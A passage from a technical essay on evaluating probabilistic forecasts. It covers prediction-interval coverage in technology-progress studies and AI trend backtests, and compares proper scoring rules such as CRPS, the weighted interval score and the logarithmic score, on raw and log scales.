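|---|---|
| Future shocks, growth rate, carry-over, volatility | 95% |
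| Future shocks, growth rate, carry-over | 88% |
| Future shocks, growth rate | 76% |
| Future shocks only | 62% |

The bottom row is realistic. Farmer and Lafond point out that the classical formula for the variance of such forecasts leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated parameters. They also cite several studies in which intervals built from a model's residuals (its errors on the data used to fit it) were too narrow.

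### Experience curves and S-curves

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) applied the same approach to a different forecasting rule, the experience curve. This rule, also called Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a constant factor every time cumulative production doubles. They used 51 of the 53 technologies and again fitted each forecast to five yearly changes.

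The expected squared error again has two parts:

σ² × (τ + (total future growth in experience)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth))

Here experience means the logarithm of cumulative production, and σ is the volatility that remains after accounting for experience. If production grows at a steady rate, the second part becomes τ²/m, as before. Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly because adding up many years reduces the fluctuations, so experience curves did only slightly better than a plain exponential trend.

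Lafond and colleagues checked the predictive distributions by comparing the PIT values of the errors with a uniform distribution. Even a correct model would not have produced exactly uniform values, because the t distribution is only approximate when the forecaster has just five changes and shocks carry over. They therefore simulated data from their own model to see how uneven the values could be by chance, and found that the real errors were compatible with the model.

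They used an autocorrelation parameter of 0.19, the average of the values measured on individual technologies after removing nine extreme ones. This raises long-run variance by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.9 for a parameter of 0.63. The value that best matched the errors was about 0.4, but it changed with the length of the fitting period and the longest lead time. In both studies, assuming independent shocks makes intervals too narrow, but the size of the correction remains uncertain.

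Lafond and colleagues also assumed that the forecaster knew future production when they tested the experience-curve forecasts. The interval for a real forecast has to allow for uncertainty about production too. Similarly, if a backtest of AI benchmark forecasts takes future training compute as given, the coverage it measures applies only to a forecaster who already knows how much compute developers will use.

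Both studies compared whole distributions with theory instead of counting how many outcomes fell inside, say, a 95% interval. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. It lists a study of how technologies spread as still in progress, and that study has since tested prediction intervals for S-curves.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, fitted three kinds of S-curve to the adoption of 120 mature technologies, using only the data up to an early point such as 5% of the eventual maximum. The Gompertz curve, a popular choice in which growth starts to slow early, gave far too low and extremely overconfident forecasts. The Bertalanffy-Richards curve, which lies between the Gompertz and the symmetric logistic, had good coverage except in the upper tail, where growth exceeded the forecast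 range too often. All three fits used the same data, so a badly chosen curve can ruin coverage even when the forecaster treats uncertainty carefully.

Wagenvoort then widened the distributions until the coverage was right. This resembles the tuning of θ, because the amount of widening came from the same 120 technologies. Refitting it with each technology left out in turn hardly changed it, so the result does not depend on any single technology. Simulated data from a correct model needed almost no widening, which suggests that real adoption departs from the model. The sample again includes only technologies that succeeded, here those that reached at least 80% of their estimated maximum.

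### Measured coverage for AI

Few backtests of AI trends report how often the truth falls inside the prediction interval. Most score only the central forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for example, compares its methods by root-mean-square error.

One exception is *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many AI models will exceed given thresholds of training compute. It checks its forecasting method on three thresholds in each year from 2020 to 2023. The 90% intervals contain all 12 actual counts, which the paper treats as considerable evidence that its intervals for future years will also contain the actual counts.

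The 12 out of 12 result is weaker evidence than it appears. In four of the cases, the interval runs from zero to zero and the count was zero, which was easy to predict for models above 10²⁵ operations in 2020. In one of the other eight, the count of 3 lies exactly on the upper edge. The counts also overlap, because a model above the highest threshold is also above the other two. Even if the eight cases were independent, intervals with 80% coverage would contain all eight counts about 17% of the time.

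*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) has much more data per period. For a given amount of training compute, it fits a boundary that a stated high share of language models should fall below. It then counts how many models fall below the boundary, both in the data used for fitting and in later periods. The actual share differs from the stated share by about 1% to 2%.

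That is a good result, but the problem is easier than forecasting the frontier. Developers release many models in each period, so an analyst can count what share falls below the boundary, while the longest time horizon of any model at the end of a year is a single value that either falls inside the interval or doesn't. Like the experience-curve forecasts, the boundary also takes compute as given.

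There is more evidence on how well AI models estimate their own uncertainty when they forecast other things. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), language models could search for information before giving 90% intervals for numerical questions. Every model's intervals contained the answer less than 90% of the time, ranging from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%.

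If the errors were normal, Gemini's intervals would have needed to be about 1.3 times as wide and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. Farmer and Lafond's basic model needed a factor of about 1.4. Newer models from the same developer generally did better, so these figures from early 2026 probably understate what current models can do. The figures don't indicate the coverage of fitted AI trends, because the questions and the method differ.

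### How many forecasts a test needs

Measuring coverage takes many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster issues ten 90% intervals, each with exactly a 90% chance of containing the actual value, and the results are independent. The chance of ten hits is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the chance of nine is 39%. That leaves a 26% chance of eight or fewer, so eight hits out of ten is little reason to call the forecaster overconfident.

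A good result is just as hard to interpret. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 75% of the time still has a 24% chance of nine or ten hits in ten forecasts. To detect the overconfidence that Farmer and Lafond found, with 76% coverage instead of 90%, an analyst needs about 40 independent forecasts. Even then, the analyst would miss it about one time in five, and would wrongly judge a well-calibrated forecaster to be overconfident about one time in 25.

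No AI series can supply 40 independent one-year forecasts. Rolling the origin forward one quarter at a time gives ten forecasts in a little over three years, but neighboring forecasts share nine months of outcomes. In the extreme case where all ten intervals hit or all ten miss, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 90% chance of ten hits and a 10% chance of none, so ten forecasts provide no more evidence than one.

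Using more series helps less than it seems to, for the same reason. About half of the questions in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concern scores on benchmarks related to AI research and development. A single advance in training methods could push most of those scores above their intervals at once. Farmer and Lafond could gain more from pooling series, because an unexpected change in the price of beer has little to do with one in the price of transistors.

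Pooling all lead times, which is tempting when samples are small, can hide errors that cancel. A method whose 90% intervals cover 99% of outcomes at three months and 81% at two years has an average coverage of 90%. Its intervals are too wide for short forecasts and too narrow for long ones, as happens when a forecaster underestimates how fast uncertainty grows. Coverage can also hide bias. If 10% of outcomes lie above a 90% interval and none below, the coverage is right, but the forecasts are probably too low. Counting misses above and below the interval separately, or plotting the probability integral transform (PIT), reveals this.

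### Wide intervals

A forecaster who knows very little can also reach the right coverage by giving wide intervals. Suppose one forecaster looks only at how much time horizons have grown in past years, while another also knows which models developers are about to release. Both could have 90% intervals that cover 90% of outcomes, but the second forecaster's could be much narrower. Because coverage doesn't measure this difference, scores for whole distributions also reward narrow intervals.

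Wagenvoort's 90% interval for the world's solar power in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 36. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower range of 18 to 290, still a factor of 16. The world now consumes roughly 80 petawatt-hours of useful energy a year. Solar adoption is still growing almost exponentially, and it is hard to estimate from data at that stage where growth will level off. AI series without a visible slowdown have the same problem.

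How useful such an interval is depends on the question. It is too wide for planning an electricity grid, but both intervals are narrow enough to exclude a typical scenario in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In that scenario, solar supplies about 7.7 petawatt-hours in 2050, which is below both intervals.

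## How is a whole forecast distribution scored?

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasts to show why coverage alone can't rank forecasters. Each outcome varied around a mean that changed from one forecast to the next. An ideal forecaster knew the current mean, while a second forecaster knew only the long-run record and issued the same wide distribution every time. Their 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, but the second forecaster's intervals were 41% wider.

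### Proper scores

A score S(F, y) gives the penalty for a predictive distribution F when the outturn is y. Lower is better here, although some papers treat scores as rewards and reverse the sign. A score is proper if a forecaster who believes F can't expect to do better by reporting some other distribution G:

E_F[S(F, Y)] ≤ E_F[S(G, Y)]

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only F achieves the minimum expected score. This applies the idea of consistency to a whole distribution instead of a single summary.

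Some improper scores look sensible. Suppose an analyst scores forecasts by the probability they gave to values within a factor of two of the outcome. A forecaster believes a time horizon is lognormal with a median of 240 minutes and a standard deviation of one doubling. If that belief is right, reporting it scores 52% on average, while claiming to be certain of 240 minutes scores 68% on average.

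Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, tried a similar score on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure. The forecasts were overconfident, with typical errors 1.55 times as large as their typical spread. They multiplied every standard deviation by the same factor and looked for the factor that scored best. Under four proper scores, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecasts. Under the score that rewards the probability placed within one millibar of the outcome, the best factor was 0.02, which left the forecasts with almost no spread and made them much worse.

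### From one quantile to several intervals

Suppose the low forecaster in the running example gives a distribution that is normal in base-2 logarithms, with a median of 120 minutes. The outcome of 240 minutes is one doubling higher. The narrow, medium and wide versions of this forecast have standard deviations of 0.25, 1 and 3 doublings. All distances below are in doublings.

Pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, it is

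τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

The medium version's 95% quantile is 375 minutes. The outturn is 0.64 doublings below it, so the loss is 0.05 × 0.64, or 0.03. The narrow version's 95% quantile is 160 minutes. The outturn is 0.59 doublings above it, so the loss is 0.95 × 0.59, or 0.56. With these unequal weights, reporting the true quantile minimizes the expected loss. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit if the outturn is below q and reduces it by τ per unit if the outturn is above. These effects balance on average when the probability of an outturn below q is τ. At the 50% level, pinball loss is half the absolute error.

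The interval score combines the pinball losses of an interval's two ends. For an interval from l to u with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outturn misses the interval)

The first term is the interval's width in doublings. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the penalty for a miss is 20 points for each doubling between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. The medium version's 90% interval, from 38 to 375 minutes, contains the outcome, so its score is its width, 3.3. The narrow version's interval is only 0.8 doublings wide but misses the outcome by 0.59 doublings, for a total score of 12.6. The wide version's interval, from 4 minutes to 61 hours, also contains the outcome, and its score is 9.9.

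Checking coverage and average width separately is a poor substitute for the interval score. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a series that is harder to predict at some times than at others. The correct 95% intervals had an average width of 4.00. Another method had almost the same coverage and an average width of 3.79, so it looked better on the two checks combined. But its intervals shrank to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, and its interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55 for the correct intervals.

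Forecasters often publish a median and several intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine them into a weighted interval score. For a median m and K intervals it is

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score of interval k)] / (K + ½)

This score equals twice the average pinball loss over all the published quantiles. With a 50% and a 90% interval, the narrow version scores 0.82, the medium version 0.53 and the wide version 0.80.

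### The continuous ranked probability score

As the number of evenly spaced quantiles grows, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The usual definition starts from the cumulative distribution F(x), the forecast probability of a value at or below x:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome y. A forecaster who knew y in advance would give this step function as F, so CRPS measures how far the forecast was from a perfect one.

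CRPS is also the integral of the Brier score, a standard measure for yes-or-no forecasts, over all thresholds for the time horizon. For each threshold x, the distribution implies a probability that the time horizon will be at most x. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. All three versions gave a 50% chance of a time horizon of at most 120 minutes. The actual time horizon was longer, so each version has a Brier score of 0.25 at that threshold.

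The form that is easiest to calculate uses two independent random draws, X and X′, from the forecast:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. On its own it would be improper, because a forecaster could minimise it by claiming to be certain of the median. Subtracting half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast removes that incentive.

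| Standard deviation | Average distance from outturn | Half the distance between draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a point forecast) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 doublings | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1 doubling | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 3 doublings | 2.53 | 1.69 | 0.83 |

For a point forecast, every draw is the same, so CRPS reduces to the absolute error. An analyst can therefore compare a bare trend line with a full distribution on one scale. If a forecaster's uncertainty really is normal, reporting the whole distribution gives an expected CRPS 29% lower than reporting only the median. In the running example, even the wide version has a lower CRPS than the point forecast, and its standard deviation would have to exceed about 3.8 doublings, a factor of 14, before its CRPS was higher.

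CRPS also distinguishes between the two forecasters with equal coverage in the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. The ideal forecaster averaged 0.56, and the one who knew only the long-run record averaged 0.78.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f(y) is the probability density the forecaster gave to the observed value y. The comparison of the three versions below uses natural logarithms and density per doubling.

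| Version | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (0.25 doublings) | 0.86 | 7.53 |
| Medium (1 doubling) | 0.60 | 1.42 |
| Wide (3 doublings) | 0.83 | 2.07 |

Both scores prefer the medium version. CRPS treats the narrow and wide versions as about equally bad, while the logarithmic score puts the narrow one far behind. The reason is clear from the formula for a normal distribution:

logarithmic score = ln σ + z²/2 + 0.92

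Here σ is the standard deviation and z is the miss in standard deviations. For the narrow version, a miss of one doubling is four standard deviations, which adds 8 points. If the miss had been two doublings, z would have been 8 and the score 31.5. CRPS would have risen only from 0.86 to 1.86, because far from the forecast it grows by one for each extra doubling.

Only differences between logarithmic scores are easy to interpret. The medium version beats the narrow one by 6.1, so it gave the outcome about 450 times as much density. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the difference, summed over many forecasts, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data support one model over another. The score can't rank bare point forecasts, because putting all the probability on one value makes the penalty for any miss infinite.

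### Distance from the outturn

The logarithmic score is local because it depends only on the density the forecast gave to the actual outcome. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* (2007) notes that it is effectively the only proper local score for a continuous variable. The argument for locality is that forecasters should be judged on the probability they gave to what happened.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that CRPS favours outcomes near a forecast's median, even if the forecaster gave them almost no probability. Suppose a forecaster expects either a plateau near 60 minutes or a breakthrough to about 960, with equal probability and a standard deviation of half a doubling around each. The CRPS is 0.86 if the result is 240 minutes and 1.06 if it is 960. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does better with a result they thought nearly impossible. The logarithmic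 score, also better when lower, is 8.2 at 240 minutes and 0.9 at 960, which is a more sensible order if the aim is to test the forecaster's theory of AI progress.

The distance between forecast and outcome matters more if someone has to act on the forecast. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If patients need 190 beds, the first forecast gets a slightly better logarithmic score because its tail is heavier. The second gets a better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second was more useful even though it gave the outcome less probability.

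The logarithmic score is also sensitive to a few bad misses. Bracher and colleagues scored 26 models from an American flu forecasting challenge and found that two did well on CRPS but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, because their tails were too thin. All the scores agreed on the best three models. The challenge's organisers had limited the effect of such misses by setting a floor of −10 on the logarithmic score, where higher is better. This made the score improper, because forecasters who had reached the floor were not penalised further for giving an outcome even less probability.

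*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) describes the disagreement about infinite penalties. Supporters think these penalties make forecasters consider every possibility carefully. Critics reply that forecasters just invent tiny probabilities to avoid them.

### How CRPS treats overconfidence

A proper score guarantees that the true distribution does best on average, but it doesn't determine which of two wrong distributions does better. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that CRPS is more lenient towards overconfidence than underconfidence, although *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a guide to scoring software, describes it as penalising both alike. If one forecast is too narrow and another is too wide by the same factor, the narrow one always has the better expected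 CRPS. For normal distributions, the wide one has the better expected logarithmic score.

Suppose outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of one doubling, and a forecaster has the right median but the wrong spread.

| Forecast standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| 1 doubling (correct) | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| 2 doublings | 0.66 | 1.74 |

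Halving the standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 8%, while doubling it raises the expected score by 16%. This asymmetry can change rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths by both scores, and one ranked sixth on the logarithmic score but second on CRPS. Forecasters with narrow distributions generally ranked at least as high on CRPS as on the logarithmic score.

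CRPS is especially insensitive to moderate overconfidence. If the median is correct and the errors are normal, predicting half the true variance, as Farmer and Lafond's basic model did, raises the expected CRPS by only 2.5%. An analyst with a dozen forecasts would be unlikely to notice this difference. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) similarly finds that the distance between distributions that underlies CRPS gives little weight to differences in spread between normal distributions.

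In a short AI backtest, a ranking by CRPS mostly reflects how close the medians were to the outcomes, while a ranking by the logarithmic score may depend on a single miss. CRPS is therefore the safer main score, provided the analyst also checks coverage. Reporting the logarithmic score as well helps catch methods whose tails are too thin.

### Spread, overprediction and underprediction

The weighted interval score splits into three parts that show why a forecast did badly. Spread is the weighted width of the intervals. Overprediction is the penalty when the outturn is below an interval or below the median, and underprediction is the penalty when it is above. With the 50% and 90% intervals used earlier, the three versions have these parts:

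| Version | Spread | Overprediction | Underprediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.05 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The narrow and wide versions have nearly equal total scores. Almost all of the narrow version's score comes from missing the actual outcome, while three quarters of the wide version's score comes from the width of its intervals.

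A well-calibrated forecast can have more underprediction than overprediction, so Bosse and colleagues warn against interpreting the difference as bias. If a lognormal forecast is scored in minutes, for example, outcomes above the median tend to be much further from it than outcomes below it. A better test for bias is to compare how many outcomes fall above and below the median.

### Averaging scores

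An average of proper scores is still proper, but some forecasts affect the average more than others. The expected CRPS of a correct normal forecast is 0.56 times its standard deviation. Uncertain long-range forecasts therefore dominate an average over several lead times, which is another reason to report each lead time separately.

Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores, which divide by a benchmark's score, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. If the benchmark's error is in the denominator, outcomes close to the benchmark count for more, so a forecaster can improve their score by moving their distribution towards it. For forecasts of yes-or-no events, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but AI backtests have few independent forecasts. It is safer to report the average scores of the method and the benchmark side by side.

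### Scoring simulation samples

Many forecasting models produce a set of simulated futures instead of a formula for the distribution. With M simulated values x₁, …, x_M, an analyst can estimate CRPS by replacing the two averages in its third form:

(1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − [1 / (2M(M − 1))] ΣΣ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

*Context is Key* (2024), a forecasting benchmark, uses an equivalent formula that sorts the samples first, which is much faster when M is large. Some papers divide by 2M² instead of 2M(M − 1), which makes the estimated spread too small and the score too high, by about 10% for a correct normal forecast with ten samples. The difference matters when comparing a method that has ten samples with one that has a thousand.

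The logarithmic score is harder to estimate because samples don't give a density at the observed value. The analyst has to smooth the samples into a curve, and the score depends on how they do this, especially in the tails, where there are few samples. Bosse and colleagues show that with small samples the estimated logarithmic score can be far from the true one.

### Scoring a few published quantiles

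If a forecaster publishes only a few quantiles, an analyst can use the weighted interval score. Cotra's forecast has a median of 24 hours and a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours, which is 1.42 doublings wide. An outcome of 48 hours would be one doubling above the median and 0.26 doublings above the top of the interval. The interval score would then be 1.42 + 5 × 0.26, or 2.73, and the weighted interval score would be 0.70.

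Scores based on different sets of quantiles aren't comparable. The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research groups, asked for 23 quantiles, including extra ones near the ends of the distribution. The medium version of the running example scores 0.53 on those quantiles, but its CRPS is 0.60. The extra quantiles have small pinball losses but count as much as the others, which lowers the average. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) corrects for uneven spacing by weighting each quantile by the range of levels it represents. Applying these weights to the medium version, and setting the loss to zero at levels 0 and 1, raises its score to 0.60.

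Whatever weights are used, the weighted interval score ignores what forecasters believed beyond their outermost quantiles. Two people could both give Cotra's three numbers, with one putting a 1% chance on a time horizon above 200 hours and the other 10%. They would get the same score whatever happened. The logarithmic score would distinguish them, but the analyst would have to guess the shape of each tail to calculate it. Bracher and colleagues reject this approach even for the Covid-19 forecasts, whose outermost quantiles were at 1% and 99%. With more than 50 states and territories, about one outcome a week would fall outside that range even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the guessed tails would strongly affect the average score.

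The full distribution only partly solves the problem, because pinball loss shrinks to zero at the most extreme quantile levels. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) concludes that CRPS is a poor indicator of how well a forecaster has judged the tails. An analyst who cares about very fast progress can instead ask for the probability of passing 200 hours and score it as a yes-or-no forecast. If the 200-hour mark was passed, a forecaster who said 10% would get a logarithmic score of 2.3, and one who said 1% would get 4.6.

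## Should distributions be scored in raw units or on a log scale?

CRPS has the same units as the series it scores, so for a series that grows by multiples, an average CRPS mostly reflects the latest and largest values. Suppose a time horizon quadruples every year, and a forecaster makes a one-year forecast in each of five consecutive years. Each forecast is the correct lognormal distribution, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. The expected CRPS in minutes also quadruples every year, so the last forecast accounts for three quarters of the average. For a price that falls fourfold every year, the first forecast accounts for three quarters. If the analyst takes logarithms before scoring, each forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.56 doublings and accounts for a fifth of the average.

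Epidemiologists have the same problem, because infections grow exponentially and case numbers vary widely between countries. The fullest study of log-scale scoring is therefore Bosse and colleagues' paper on transformed scales for epidemic forecasts.

### Growth too low and growth too high

They start with two point forecasts that get the average growth rate wrong by the same amount ε, one too low and one too high. After a lead time t, the absolute error of the low forecast divided by that of the high one is

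exp(−εt)

This is always below 1, so raw errors penalise underpredicting growth less than overpredicting it. The imbalance worsens with lead time, as it did in the running example.

CRPS generalises absolute error, so it has the same imbalance. The table shows scores for three lognormal forecasts of the 240-minute outcome, each with a standard deviation of one doubling.

| Expected doublings in the year | Median | CRPS in minutes | CRPS in doublings |
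|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 minutes | 70 | 0.60 |
| 2.8 | 418 minutes | 121 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 480 minutes | 162 | 0.60 |

The forecaster who expected 2.8 doublings was closer to the true growth rate than the forecaster who expected 1, but scored much worse in minutes.

The scale matters because CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. In minutes, the thresholds between 960 and 1,920 count 16 times as much as those between 60 and 120, because that range contains 16 times as many minutes. On a log scale, both ranges are one doubling and count equally. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), a guide to scoring software, explains that transforming the forecast and the outcome before calculating CRPS is the same as weighting each threshold by the slope of the transformation. For the natural logarithm, the weight at threshold x is 1/x.

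Those weights make the lower tail of a forecast much more important. Moving the 5% quantile of a time-horizon forecast from 30 minutes to 1 minute changes it by 29 minutes, but by 4.9 doublings. Bosse and colleagues show how this can reverse a ranking with two forecasts of a count, both with a mean of 10 but one much wider. If the outcome is far above 10, the wide forecast scores better in raw units. On the log scale it scores worse, because it put a lot of probability on values near zero.

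### Three ways to read a log-scale CRPS

A log-scale score can be read, first, as a relative error. For point forecasts, Bosse and colleagues found that the natural-log error stays close to sMAPE even when the forecast is off by a factor of two or three. At a factor of three, the log error is 1.10 and sMAPE is 100%. Log-scale CRPS extends this kind of relative error to whole distributions.

Dividing the log-scale CRPS by the lead time, as with a log error, gives the CRPS of the growth-rate forecast that the distribution implies. For example, a CRPS of 0.60 doublings at a lead time of two years becomes 0.30 doublings a year.

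The last reading concerns the score's expected size. A correct normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π. After taking natural logs, this becomes approximately

(σ/μ)/√π

where μ is the mean. If σ is always the same share of μ, say 20%, the expected score is about 0.11 whether the mean is ten minutes or ten thousand. The approximation needs a fairly narrow distribution, but for lognormal forecasts the result is exact: the expected score depends only on the spread of the logarithms. This is a reasonable assumption for AI series if forecasters can predict growth equally well at any level.

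Taking logs removes the effect of the level but not the effect of lead time, so long-range forecasts still dominate a pooled average.

### Rescoring the European Covid-19 forecasts

Bosse and colleagues tested these ideas on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of cases and deaths from many research teams. They used the seven models with the most complete records, covering 32 locations and lead times of one to four weeks between March 2021 and December 2022. They computed the weighted interval score for each forecast twice, first on raw counts and then on the natural log of the count plus 1.

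In raw counts, the Hub's ensemble, which combines the submitted models, had a mean score of 15,840 for cases and 31 for deaths, so an average across both would have measured almost only the case forecasts. On the log scale, the means were 0.27 for cases and 0.23 for deaths.

A power law fitted to the raw scores shows how they depend on the level. It makes the score proportional to the forecast median raised to a power β. Logarithms are the right correction if β is 1, meaning that errors are proportional to the level, and a square root is right if β is ½. Across both targets and all four lead times, β was between 0.83 and 0.89, much closer to 1 than to ½. For two-week case forecasts, the fit implies that raising the median from 10 to 100,000 multiplies the typical raw score by about 3,200. After a square root, the same change still raises the score more than tenfold. After a logarithm, it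 roughly halves the score, so logarithms slightly overcorrected.

Changing the scale also changed which mistakes affected the score most. In Germany in May 2022, the ensemble predicted rising cases when they were already falling. Missed peaks like this added a lot to the raw score but much less to the log score, because the errors were modest in relative terms. In July 2021, the ensemble missed the start of an upswing while numbers were still low, which added very little to the raw score but was penalised heavily by the log score.

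For any single forecast target, the seven models ranked in much the same order on both scales, but rankings of average scores changed considerably, and more so at longer lead times. The ensemble ranked first on both scales. One model that tended to overshoot did relatively better on case forecasts when scored in logs. The Hub's simple baseline model did worse in logs because its intervals often included zero, which made them extremely wide in relative terms. These comparisons leave out about 13% of the observations, which the Hub had marked as anomalies, and a few wildly wrong forecasts that would otherwise have dominated the averages.

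AI capability series have had upswings but few peaks. A forecaster who failed in 2023 to predict the faster growth in METR's time horizons made that error while the values were small. In a rolling-origin test scored in minutes, that error would add very little to the total compared with an ordinary error in 2026.

### Which transformations keep a score proper

A forecaster's distribution for the time horizon implies a distribution for its logarithm. If the logarithm is scored with a proper score, reporting that distribution honestly still gives the best expected score. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) prove this for transformations in general in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*. A strictly proper score also stays strictly proper if the transformation is one-to-one, as every strictly increasing function is. Rounding to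 the nearest day is not one-to-one, so two different beliefs could get the same score.

The analyst has to transform the whole distribution. Quantiles are easy to transform because the logarithm of the 80% quantile is the 80% quantile of the logarithm, so each of Cotra's three figures converts directly. A mean doesn't convert this way, because the logarithm of a lognormal's mean is higher than the mean of its logarithms. If a forecaster published only a mean and a standard deviation in minutes, the analyst doesn't have enough information to compute a log-scale score.

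The transformation also can't depend on anything unknown when the forecast is made. Bosse and colleagues note that dividing forecasts and outcomes by the last value observed before the forecast is safe, while dividing by the outcome itself can make a score improper.

Calculating CRPS in raw units and then taking the logarithm is also unsound, because it can reward overconfidence. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, outcomes were lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logs. A forecast with that same standard deviation had the best average score under both raw-unit CRPS and log-scale CRPS. When the logarithm of raw-unit CRPS was used instead, the best average score went to a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.9, which was too narrow. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) states that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper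 when it is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added, but not when it is transformed nonlinearly.

### Why the logarithmic score needs no choice of scale

The logarithmic score ranks forecasts the same way whether they are expressed in minutes, hours or doublings. At the running example's outcome of 240 minutes, one doubling is 240 × ln 2, or about 166 minutes, so every forecast's density per doubling is 166 times its density per minute. Switching from doublings to minutes therefore adds ln 166, or 5.1, to every score and leaves the differences between forecasts unchanged. Any other smooth one-to-one transformation also preserves these differences.

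*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* criticizes CRPS because transforming the variable can change which of two forecasts scores better. In its example, two forecasts of wind speed are also forecasts of wind power, since power depends on the cube of speed. For speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9, one forecast gets the better CRPS when the analyst scores speed, and the other does when the analyst scores power.

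It is fair to warn against choosing the scale after seeing the results, but CRPS needs a scale because it measures how far a forecast was from the outcome. The logarithmic score avoids the choice of scale only by ignoring that distance.

### The scaled CRPS

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, keep the original units and correct for each forecast's own uncertainty instead. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, their scaled CRPS is

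½ × (1 + CRPS/e + ln(2e))

Here e is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, which is also the CRPS that a forecaster expects if their distribution is right. Dividing by e reduces the penalty for a large miss if the forecaster had said it was likely. Exaggerating the uncertainty doesn't help, because it raises the last term, ln e. If the forecaster's true expected CRPS is a, then a/e + ln e is smallest when e equals a.

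They illustrate this correction with pedestrian counts from 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out the roughly 20 segments with the highest predicted counts halved the average CRPS but changed the scaled CRPS much less. They also simulated series whose volatility varied over time and checked how often each score ranked the true model above slightly wrong ones. Scaled CRPS did almost exactly as well as the logarithmic score, and ordinary CRPS did considerably worse.

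For AI series, however, scaled CRPS still favors low forecasts, although it stops large values from dominating. In the running example, with a standard deviation of one doubling, the low forecast scores 3.48 and the high one 3.92, and the gap would still be 0.44 if every value were 100 times larger. The low forecast gets the better score even though both got growth wrong by the same amount. Bosse and colleagues object that the scaled score isn't a measure of relative error and lacks a simple interpretation. It also fails for point forecasts, whose e is zero, so it can't compare a bare trend line with a distribution.

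An analyst can combine the two methods by calculating scaled CRPS on the logged values. Taking logs treats high and low growth alike, and the scaling stops the more uncertain long-range forecasts from dominating the average.

### Square roots and counts

Taking square roots is a compromise between raw units and a log scale. In the running example, the high forecast's error is twice the low one's in minutes, 1.4 times the low one's after taking square roots, and equal to it after taking logs. Square roots suit counts of independent events, whose variance roughly equals their mean, and unlike logs, they are defined at zero. They might suit forecasts of how many AI models will pass a compute threshold in a year, but one developer's release often prompts another's, which would make the variance of these counts larger than their mean.

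### When raw units are better

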